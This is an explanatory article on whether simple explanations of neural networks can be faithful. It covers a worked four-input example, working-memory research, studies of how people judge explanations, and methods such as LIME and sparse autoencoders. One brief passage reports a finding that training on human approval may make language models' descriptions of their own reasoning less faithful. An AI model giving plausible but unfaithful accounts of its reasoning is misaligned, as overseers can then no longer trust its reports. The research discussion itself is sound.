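# Simple explanations of complex neural networks, and whether they can be faithful when the network outperforms people

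## What it means for an explanation to be simple and to be faithful

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, instead of on rules that a programmer wrote. It turns its input (a photograph, a sentence, a position in a board game) into numbers, multiplies and adds them according to the weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and repeats these last two steps through many layers to produce an output. To set the weights, a training algorithm runs the network on one example after another and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and nobody decides what a particular weight is for.

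An explanation of such a model is a description, in any form, meant to let a person understand what the model does or how it does it. A list of the model's weights is complete, but it explains nothing to a person. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a network that learns to recognise objects can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students understand well. After training, nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights and elementary operations. Part of the problem is the number of weights. The language model Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. A person reading one per second without sleep would need about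 89,000 years.

Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, notes that one could "explain" any output by writing down the full chain of functions that produced it, but this would not help anyone understand it. A usable explanation therefore has to be far smaller than the model, and it usually has to leave something out. This would be true even for a much smaller network. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise by nature.

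### Forms of explanation

Researchers explain neural networks in a handful of ways. A feature attribution scores each piece of an input, such as a word or a patch of pixels, by how much it contributed to the output. A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, trained to imitate the complex one and interpreted in its place. Other researchers find and name features inside the network. In this sense, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer). A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour. Explanations can also be written in ordinary language, and language models readily produce such explanations of themselves.

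Any of these can be global or local. A global explanation covers every input the model might receive, while a local one covers a single input or a small region around it. Local explanations are easier to keep short, but the correct one can depend on the question being asked. Camburu shows this with an imaginary program that scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good"; failing that, 0.7 if it contains "nice"; failing that, 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient set of words selects "nice" alone. A method based on Shapley values, which average what each word adds over all the combinations of the other words, gives "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, because the review would still score 0.6 without "nice". Both answers are correct, so even when a program is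 four lines long and entirely known, its local explanation can depend on what the reader wants to ask.

### A model with four inputs

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model. For outputs, the usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which the explanation predicts the same output as the model. If M is the model, E the explanation and x₁ to x_N the test inputs, then

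agreement rate = (number of inputs xᵢ for which E(xᵢ) = M(xᵢ)) / N.

The size of an explanation is how much a reader must take in. People measure it in rules, features, graph nodes, words or bits, and the choice of unit matters. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines the quantity behind these measures as the mental effort an explanation requires of its reader, but finds that nearly all the formulas in the literature count size in some way. Size and effort can differ. For example, compressing a text into a zip file makes it shorter but no easier to understand.

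Suppose a model has four yes/no inputs, A, B, C and D. Its output equals A, except when B and C are yes and D is no, in which case it gives the opposite of A. There are only 16 possible combinations of inputs, so we can check any explanation against all of them.

| Explanation | What the reader must take in | Agreement on all 16 inputs | Agreement where B and C are both yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is always yes | no inputs | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2 of 4 |
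| The output is A | 1 input | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 of 4 |
| The output is A, or its opposite when B and C are yes | 3 inputs | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 of 4 |
| The output is A, or its opposite when B and C are yes and D is no | 4 inputs | 16 of 16 (100%) | 4 of 4 |
| A table of every answer | 4 inputs, 16 rows | 16 of 16 (100%) | 4 of 4 |

The explanation "the output is A" mentions one input and is right seven times out of eight. Making it exact requires one exception that involves the other three inputs, which illustrates the trade-off between size and faithfulness. But a longer explanation isn't always more faithful. Adding an exception for every case where B and C are both yes leaves the agreement rate unchanged, because the explanation is now wrong on two other combinations of inputs.

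The average also doesn't show where the errors are. The explanation "the output is A" makes both of its mistakes on the four inputs where B and C are yes, so it is right on only half of them, and it is wrong on both of those where D is no. A tester who drew ten inputs at random would have about a one-in-four chance of missing both mistakes. The 87.5% figure also applies only if all 16 inputs are equally common. If the model moves to a setting where B and C are always yes, the explanation's accuracy drops to 50%.

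How simple a faithful local explanation can be depends on the input. When A is yes and the rest are no, the explanation needs only A, because changing B, C or D alone doesn't change the output. When A, B and C are yes and D is no, it needs all four, because changing any one of them flips the output.

The exact rule in the fourth row, including its exception, is far shorter than the table and gets every output right. This is possible because the model is regular. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition, so it will always diverge from the model on some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and recommend that researchers grade faithfulness by degree, per task or per region of inputs. This advice is sound, but the rule shows that their premise is a little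 too strong, at least for outputs. Whether large networks are regular enough to have short exact explanations is partly an empirical question and partly a question for proofs about how short such explanations can be.

The same measure is used on a larger scale with language models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) replaced parts of a language model with more readable substitutes and checked how often the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) stayed the same. For the smallest model tested, it did so 98.7% of the time. That is high, but the figure doesn't show where the disagreements occur. Two models can also pick the same token every time while assigning quite different probabilities to the rest, so the paper compared the probabilities too.

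### The same answers by different steps

The faithfulness discussed so far is behavioural, meaning that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the steps in the explanation to match the steps inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this explanatory faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They require the intermediate values that the explanation predicts at each layer to closely match the network's actual activations across the inputs in question.

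*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, and the sorted list alone doesn't show which one was used. Similarly, the four-input model could check whether the exception applies and flip A if it does, or it could look up the answer in a stored table of 16 rows. The rule with its exception gives the correct output in both cases, but it describes how the model computes that output only in the first.

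A standard tool can produce a simple explanation that matches a network's outputs but misdescribes how the network computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes an experiment on a small network built by hand so that its workings were known exactly. The network takes two pairs of yes/no inputs and determines whether exactly one input in each pair is true. It does this in two steps, with the second layer using what the first has computed. The researchers then trained a replacement network, of a kind used to trace circuits in language models, rewarding it for accuracy and for having few active features. A longer post on the experiment reports that the replacement reproduced all 16 outputs perfectly without using its second layer, because eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Cutting the link between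 the original network's layers broke it, which showed that the original relied on a second step that the explanation left out.

One reader of the post replied that unfaithfulness is a concern only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions out of distribution, that is, on inputs that differ in kind from those used for fitting. The researchers answered that two machines could multiply by different methods and agree on every number anyone tried, so claiming that an explanation matches the model's steps is stronger than claiming that it predicts well on new inputs. Whether the steps matter depends on the explanation's purpose. An explanation with the wrong steps can be good enough for forecasting the model's behaviour, provided the forecasts hold up where they are needed, but not for finding out whether the model calculates an answer or retrieves a memorised one.

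Many different explanations can match a network's outputs, even when the network is tiny. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exactly one of these two inputs is true", then tested every possible circuit in it. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's outputs without error. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 ways consistent with the activations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of such interpretations from 38 to 910,000, although training the network on several tasks at once reduced it. Preferring the smallest circuit did not identify a unique one. Nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a large model, so the numbers do not carry over directly, but the burden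 of proof is on anyone who thinks the ambiguity disappears with scale.

The terminology in this area can easily mislead. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) counts a circuit as faithful if disabling every connection outside it leaves the model's performance on the task unchanged. This test is useful, but it measures only behaviour, and all 85 of the circuits above would pass it.

### Whether people believe it, and whether they can use it

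Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive account of the model's reasoning. If the account is wrong, being persuasive makes it more harmful. They also argue that people should not rate faithfulness by their own judgment, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current practice overemphasises plausibility when language models describe their own reasoning, and suggests that training on human approval may make those descriptions less faithful.

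Usefulness does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to "explain" a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show what the model had relied on.

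A simulation test gets closer by measuring whether someone who has the explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs without access to the model. A person told "the output is A" would predict the four-input model correctly on 14 of 16 inputs. Someone looking at the full table could get all 16, but many people recalling the table from memory would do worse than with the one-line version. The test therefore measures the explanation and its reader together, which is a strength but also one way evaluation can come to favour short explanations.

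Readers differ in how much length and error they will tolerate in an explanation. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs a short list of changes that will actually alter the decision, with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The scientist may gladly read a longer explanation and weed out false leads, because missing a discovery would be worse.

That scientist is in a harder position than the reader of the four-input model, which has only one exception, made up entirely of things that have names. A large network may have more exceptions than anyone could read. A superhuman model, one that performs its task better than the best people, may also rely on machine-only concepts, which are regularities that people have no idea of or word for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate the concepts that people could learn with effort and good teaching from "alien" ones that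 they never could. They conjecture that little of what matters in a model's behaviour is alien, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for this. This raises the question of how the trade-off between an explanation's size and its faithfulness changes when there are too many exceptions to take in and some depend on concepts the reader does not yet know.

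## How much people can take in, and whether they prefer simple explanations

How many exceptions a reader can take in depends largely on working memory, which holds information while people use it. To apply a rule to a new input, a reader has to keep the rule's conditions in mind, compare them with the input and keep track of the results so far. Since the 1950s, psychologists have lowered their usual estimate of working memory's capacity from seven items to about four.

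### Working memory and chunks

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, observed that people can repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once, and can sort simple stimuli such as tones into about seven categories. He suspected that the match was a coincidence. His more lasting idea was the chunk, a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one. The string BBCNASAFBI has ten letters, but anyone who knows the three organisations only has to remember three things. Miller also described a man who taught himself to translate binary digits into ordinary numbers, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits without error. In groups of five, 40 binary digits become eight numbers (10110, for example, is 22).

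*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) compared a wide range of later experiments and concluded that the real limit averages about four chunks. People can reach seven when they rehearse the items silently or merge them into groups of a size the experimenter doesn't know. When an experiment prevents both, they remember three to five chunks. A later review, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives the same range for young adults.

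*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* summarises an experiment by Chen and Cowan that tested whether the limit applies to chunks. Participants learned some words in pairs beforehand. When they could not rehearse silently, they recalled about three chunks whether each chunk was a single word or a pair, so learning the pairs doubled the number of words they remembered. But in an earlier experiment that allowed rehearsal and counted only words recalled in the right order, a list of four learned pairs was no easier than a list of eight single words, so the amount of material can matter as well as the number of chunks. Four is a rough figure because psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes.

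Expertise makes the chunks larger but doesn't increase their number. A chess master who briefly sees a position from a real game can replace 20 or more pieces correctly. When the same pieces are placed at random, the master does no better than a weaker player, so the skill can't come from a generally superior memory. In *Chunks in expert memory*, Gobet and Clarkson asked players to reconstruct positions from memory and found that, in most cases, they replaced no more than three chunks. A master who remembers 20 pieces in three chunks must be holding about seven pieces in each.

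The size of an explanation therefore depends partly on its reader. A physician may take in a cluster of symptoms as one disorder, while the patient has to remember each symptom separately. Machine-only concepts are likely to be hard to explain for the same reason. Nobody has a chunk for them yet, so a reader has to assemble each one from smaller parts, and each part takes up some of the reader's limited working memory.

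### Variables that have to be considered together

Remembering four things is easier than working out how they affect one another. For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues asked participants to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when a fertiliser helps one crop and harms another. In a three-way interaction, the difference in the fertiliser's effect between crops depends on a third variable, such as rainfall. If each variable has two values, three variables have 8 combinations, four have 16 and five have 32.

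Halford and colleagues chose this task because it is hard to split into smaller ones, so participants had to consider all the variables together. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

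In the four-input model from the previous section, all the inputs interact, but the exact rule is easy to follow. A reader can check whether B and C are yes and D is no, remember only the answer, and then decide whether to reverse A. The limit of four therefore applies to how much of an explanation the reader must consider at once, and a much longer explanation can still be usable if it breaks into small steps. Training does not guarantee that a neural network's computation will break up this way.

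When it announced the result, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that a worker who exceeds the limit may fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves some factors out. The danger is greatest under time pressure or when unusual combinations of circumstances are likely. With the four-input model, such a person would go by A alone and be wrong only in the exceptional cases. People who receive a complete explanation can therefore still oversimplify it themselves.

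### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Limits measured with digits and graphs may not carry over to explanations of models, so researchers have also tested such explanations directly. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. Participants read rules that supposedly came from a machine learning system that had studied the food preferences or medical treatments of aliens. The aliens ensured that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could control their form, and varied three things:

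- the size of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output);
- the number of newly defined concepts (1, 3 or 5);
- the number of times each condition reappeared (2 to 5).

Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation against the rules, or decide whether changing the input would make a difference. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed data from only 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions.

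New concepts slowed readers most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, compared with about one second for each extra line. Overall, new concepts added around 20 seconds, length around 10 seconds, and repeated conditions at most a few seconds. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two settings, and the effect of repetition in neither. On this evidence, repetition hardly matters to readers, although designers of rule-learning programs had worked to avoid it.

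Readers were slower when the rules gave a concept a name. Some rule sets defined a term on its own line and then used it, while others spelled out the same conditions wherever they applied. Readers were about 8 seconds faster in the food setting and 13 seconds faster in the medical one when everything was spelled out, even though the lines were longer. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) were surprised to find the same pattern in a forerunner of the study, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* One possible reason is that a new name isn't yet a chunk, so the reader has to look back at its definition. Each question in the 2019 study concerned a different alien, which left little opportunity for learning.

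None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The type of question did, with people making more mistakes about the effect of changing an input than when predicting the recommendation. Lage and colleagues attribute the lack of other effects to their instructions, which put accuracy ahead of speed. People were much less accurate in pilot studies that pressed them to answer quickly or within a time limit. Complexity seems to slow readers down, and it may well also make them less accurate if they can't take the extra time.

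### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

A reader who can predict a model well may still not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the multipliers, which in the two-feature version were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Others saw only the predicted price. The researchers chose nearly all the apartments so that both versions predicted the same rounded price and only the presentation differed.

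In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw how the two-feature model worked were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow it, because the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its prices.

The last two apartments in the test were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the bathrooms added $1.05 million to the apartment's predicted price. Participants who saw the multipliers had the information they needed to spot the problem, yet they corrected the price less than participants who were not shown how the model worked. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high,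 gave the same result.

The number of features had little to do with this. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and people who saw its workings again corrected its mistakes less than people who did not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, when participants estimated every price before they learned that a model existed. In the fourth, visible workings made no significant difference among participants who saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

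Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the figures overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment. The effect of the warning fits this account, but two multipliers put little load on working memory. People may also have found the price more convincing because they could see how it added up, and the experiments don't separate these possibilities. Overload is a better explanation of the results for the visible eight-feature model. In the first two experiments, the people who saw it were the worst at predicting the model's prices, strayed furthest from those prices and made the least accurate estimates of their own for ordinary apartments. The researchers found this pattern in an analysis they hadn't planned, so it is weaker evidence than the results of their planned tests.

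### Complex algorithms that people can predict

The studies of apartment prices and alien diets used simple models. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) included far more complex ones and found that people could predict some of them without any explanation. The researchers assigned each of 1,250 people to one of 25 algorithms that ranked political posts from Twitter/X. The algorithms ranged from a simple count of likes to ones that used large language models, for instance to score the quality of the writing. Participants studied a ranked feed, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

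The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm was available (its underlying idea comes readily to mind), compact (people can treat its behaviour as a single idea) and aligned (people and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way). Participants were right 85% of the time on the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time on the other 20. The lowest score among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the other 20 was 61.6%.

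The amount of computation an algorithm required had little effect on how well people could predict it. People could predict a language model's ratings of writing quality because their own ratings would have been similar. An algorithm that ranked posts by the proportion of commas in their punctuation takes only a few lines of code, but people did little better than chance at predicting it because hardly anyone thought of looking at commas. Ranking by the number of likes was the easiest algorithm to predict, but adding random errors to the counts lowered accuracy to just over 60%.

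Some participants made good predictions from a wrong theory. One put the post with fewer words first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others placed posts of certain ages lower and almost perfectly predicted a ranking based on first-person pronouns. These theories had high behavioural faithfulness on the test posts but no mechanistic faithfulness. The two participants who used age would probably have failed on new posts in which age and pronouns did not happen to go together.

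These numbers somewhat overstate the support for the three conditions. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met each condition, and they compared posts from opposite ends of the ranking, which made prediction easier. Alignment also nearly assumes the result, because people who apply an idea exactly as the algorithm does will necessarily predict it once they find the idea. But finding the idea was harder than applying it. Only 133 participants described the algorithm's rule correctly or nearly so, and 125 of them had one of the five predictable algorithms. Those whose description matched completely predicted correctly 97.5% of the time.

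A superhuman model may fail two of these conditions. It may use machine-only concepts, which are by definition unavailable to people. It must also disagree with people on some inputs in order to outperform them, and on those inputs it isn't aligned in this sense, even if the task is familiar. People could therefore predict the model well on ordinary cases but fail on those where it outperforms them.

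### The preference for fewer causes

Finding short explanations easier to use is different from preferring to believe them. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) provides the best-known evidence that people do prefer simple explanations, measuring simplicity by the number of causes. Participants read about an alien with two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two diseases could explain one each. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease, and they needed disproportionately strong evidence before they favoured two diseases.

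This preference can lead people to the less likely answer. Suppose each of the two separate diseases independently affects one alien in 10, while the single disease affects one in 200. About one alien in 100 then has both separate diseases, so the two-disease explanation is twice as likely as the simpler one. In Lombrozo's experiments, people who settled on a simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate how common its cause was. But participants did accept the more complex explanation when the probabilities clearly supported it.

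People seem to favour single causes when they build their own theories too. In the experiment on social media feeds, 52% of participants ended up with a theory with only one feature, and so did almost half of those whose theory was wrong. More than 50 people, however, described adding features after feedback during practice contradicted their first idea. People whose theories had several features usually didn't say how the features combined, which made the theories hard to disprove and of little use for prediction.

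How simple people want an explanation to be also depends on what it explains. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, found that people expect an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. Someone who thinks of a neural network as very complicated might therefore distrust a one-cause explanation of its behaviour, even if it is correct.

### Longer rules and longer answers

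Machine learning researchers have often assumed that people also prefer short rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested this by showing crowdsourcing workers pairs of machine-learned rules and asking which was more plausible. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people over five experiments, including 1,002 in the main test of length. Each pair contained a shorter and a longer rule that applied to a similar number of cases. The rules concerned traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. For example, one mushroom rule with a single condition about odour was paired with a rule about gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore colour.

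Workers preferred longer rules in two of the four domains, cities and mushrooms, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Length made no significant difference in the other two, films and traffic accidents.

This preference may have come partly from how people read the word "and". Fürnkranz and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. 85% of participants said she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Some people may read "and" as combining two groups, as in "friends and colleagues", but in a rule it limits the cases to those that meet both conditions.

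The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with workers who had first passed questions about the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. But the extra questions eliminated 44% of candidates in the mushroom test, up from 13%, so the two groups of workers may have differed in other ways.

The mushroom result also rests on only 10 pairs of rules. The researchers treated all 250 judgments of those pairs as independent, although they came from 84 people, which makes the preference for longer rules look more certain than it is. The evidence that people don't prefer short rules is stronger, since it holds across all four domains. But the rules tested had only a handful of conditions, so the results give no reason to think that people would welcome a rule with 50 conditions.

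In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told workers how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. Workers favoured rules that were right more often, but the number of films had no significant effect on their choices. Yet the evidence for a rule that is right 53% of the time over 55 films is much weaker than for one that is right 52% of the time over 995. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and be right more often on them, so overlooking the number of cases gives longer rules an advantage.

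Experts can also object to short explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The experts preferred a method that listed the weight of every attribute for and against a diagnosis.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident that a language model's answers were correct, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Bussone and colleagues (2015), cited by Lage and colleagues, found a similar problem with medical decision support. Overly detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much, while short or absent explanations avoided this but reduced trust. Users can therefore rate explanations more highly for being long as well as for being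 short.

### Four meanings of "simple"

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people call an explanation simple for at least four reasons: it names few causes, its text is short, its ideas are familiar, or its wording is fluent. An explanation can have any of these properties without the others. "A virus did it" is short and names one cause, but a reader in 1700 would not have understood it. Defining a technical term can shorten a text but give the reader a new idea to learn.

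People prefer explanations with fewer causes, unless one with more causes is clearly more probable or the event itself seems complex. The results on rule length are compatible with this. Each additional disease in Lombrozo's task was another thing that had to be true, whereas each additional condition in a rule about mushrooms is a property the mushroom is already known to have, so readers may treat it as further support for the conclusion.

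Short text is easier to use, but people don't reliably find it more convincing. Participants in the study of alien diets and medicines rated longer rule sets as harder to use, and also took longer to use them. Since they could earn more per hour by finishing sooner, their ratings may partly reflect their pay. Shorter text didn't raise people's judgments of plausibility or confidence, and longer text sometimes did.

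These experiments provide the least evidence about fluent wording. Fürnkranz and colleagues put all their rules into the same plain template, so neither rule in a pair had an advantage in style. Lage and colleagues found in pilot studies that people followed a set of rules more easily as a list than as paragraphs, which suggests that ordinary prose isn't always the easiest format. But neither team tested whether a well-written explanation is more convincing than a clumsy one with the same content. This gap is important because language models produce fluent explanations whether or not they are faithful.

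The most consistent evidence is that people find explanations easier to use, and are more likely to choose them, when the ideas are familiar. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students found larger models more comprehensible when the subject was employment, which they probably knew something about, and smaller ones more comprehensible when it was contact lenses. In another study Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, people rated rules about the quality of life in cities. They gave high ratings to a rule about having hosted the Summer Olympics and low ratings to one that counted the records and companies associated with a city, although both rules predicted quality of life well.

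Familiarity also draws people to wrong explanations. In the social media experiment, 44% of participants whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement believed that it used them. Those signs appeared on every post, and most people already associate them with how feeds work. People would likewise be drawn to an explanation of a superhuman model in familiar terms, whether or not the model used anything like those terms.

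## How explanation methods cut a model down to a readable size

A reader can consider only about four things at once, which is too few to take in a whole network, so researchers have to decide which parts to show. In most methods, they do this by setting a limit, such as a maximum number of features, a maximum tree depth or a word limit. The explanation leaves out whatever exceeds the limit. Some methods measure how much is missing, but others give the reader no way of knowing.

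### Imitating the model from outside

To build a surrogate model, researchers need only the complex model's inputs and outputs. The best-known technique is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input x as

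ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where:

- f is the complex model, and f(x) is, for example, the probability it assigns to a class;
- G is a family of simple models, such as linear models or decision trees, and g is any one of them;
- πₓ weights other inputs by how close they are to x;
- L(f, g, πₓ) is the disagreement between f and g around x, using those weights;
- Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model;
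- argmin means "choose the g that makes the sum smallest", and ξ(x) is the g that wins.

The simple model takes a list of yes/no answers about whether each recognisable piece, such as a word, is present, rather than the raw input. To estimate L, LIME makes altered copies of x, for instance by deleting words, runs the complex model on each copy and gives the most weight to the copies closest to x. The reason, given in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), is that a simple model may match a complex one near one input even if it can't match it everywhere. Users usually set a maximum number of non-zero weights in the simple model, which turns Ω into a hard limit.

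The four-input model from the first section, which returns A except when B and C are yes and D is no, shows what an explanation can lose under such a limit. When A, B and C are yes and D is no, the output is no, and changing any one input turns it to yes. We can fit a linear model to these five cases, the original input and its four variants, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. We weight the cases equally to keep the arithmetic short, although LIME would give the original input more weight.

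| How many of the four inputs the linear model may use | Its score for the original input (the model's output is 0) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 |

With one or two inputs, the linear model gives the wrong answer for the case it is meant to explain. LIME calculates the error, L, to minimise it, so its size is available, but a reader who sees only a list of weights won't know it.

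A decision tree can describe the whole model instead of its output for one input. The researcher runs the complex model on many inputs, trains a tree to reproduce its outputs (rather than the true answers), and either limits the tree's depth or cuts off the lower branches afterwards. For the four-input model, a tree of depth one splits on A and agrees with the model on 14 of 16 inputs. No tree of depth two or three does better, because the exception involves all four inputs. A tree of depth four, with eight end points, matches the model on all 16. Someone who deepened the tree one level at a time until agreement stopped rising would stop at depth one and miss the exception.

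Some surrogates make the trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness explicit. Subhash and colleagues describe a method by Lakkaraju and colleagues that approximates a model with nested if-then rules. The method counts the rules, their conditions and the overlap between outer and inner conditions. It also counts the inputs on which the rules and the model disagree, so a user can see how much an extra rule reduces disagreement, at least on the inputs tested.

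Feature attributions become short only when somebody shows just the highest scores. Subhash and colleagues report a measure by Nguyen and Martínez, which is the smallest number of features that must be kept for the expected error to stay below a chosen tolerance. Even the full list of scores doesn't show when several features produce an output only in combination, because each feature is scored separately.

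### Rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers who want to explain a model's steps as well as its outputs have to start from its activations, and for several years they thought single neurons were the wrong thing to study. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) noted that networks often pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron, and built small networks to study how this happens. They attributed it to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, likewise describe concepts as overlapping in the activations.

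A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It takes a list of activations, a, and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

â = b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one feature, each s is that feature's strength on this input (zero for most features), m is the number of features in the dictionary, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

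loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rewritten ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths of the active features (strengths are never negative). The researcher chooses λ, and a larger λ gives fewer active features but a larger error. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features, which fixes the size of the explanation for each input in advance.

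Interesting Engineering's *What makes AI brains tick?* describes an early use, a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic researchers broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal terms and Hebrew text. To understand the layer's response to one input, a person only has to read about the features active on that input, but to understand the whole layer they must learn the full dictionary of features.

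For any input, researchers can calculate the part a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, a − â, and they can also put â back into the network and see how much worse it performs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Even with a dictionary of 16 million features, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The missing part may also matter more to the output than its size suggests, so a small reconstruction error isn't reassuring by itself. Claflin observes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that autoencoders with accurate reconstructions still cause odd errors in behaviour and contain features that mix concepts.

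The measurement gives the size of the missing part, but not what it represents. Some of it may be features too rare for any practical dictionary to pick up. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah as saying that a large fraction of a neural network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Making the dictionary larger reduces the error but changes the features. In the 512-neuron experiment, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) split into three in a larger dictionary, including one mainly for digits and one mainly for letters. The dictionary size therefore partly determines which concepts a researcher finds. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same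 model also got different results.

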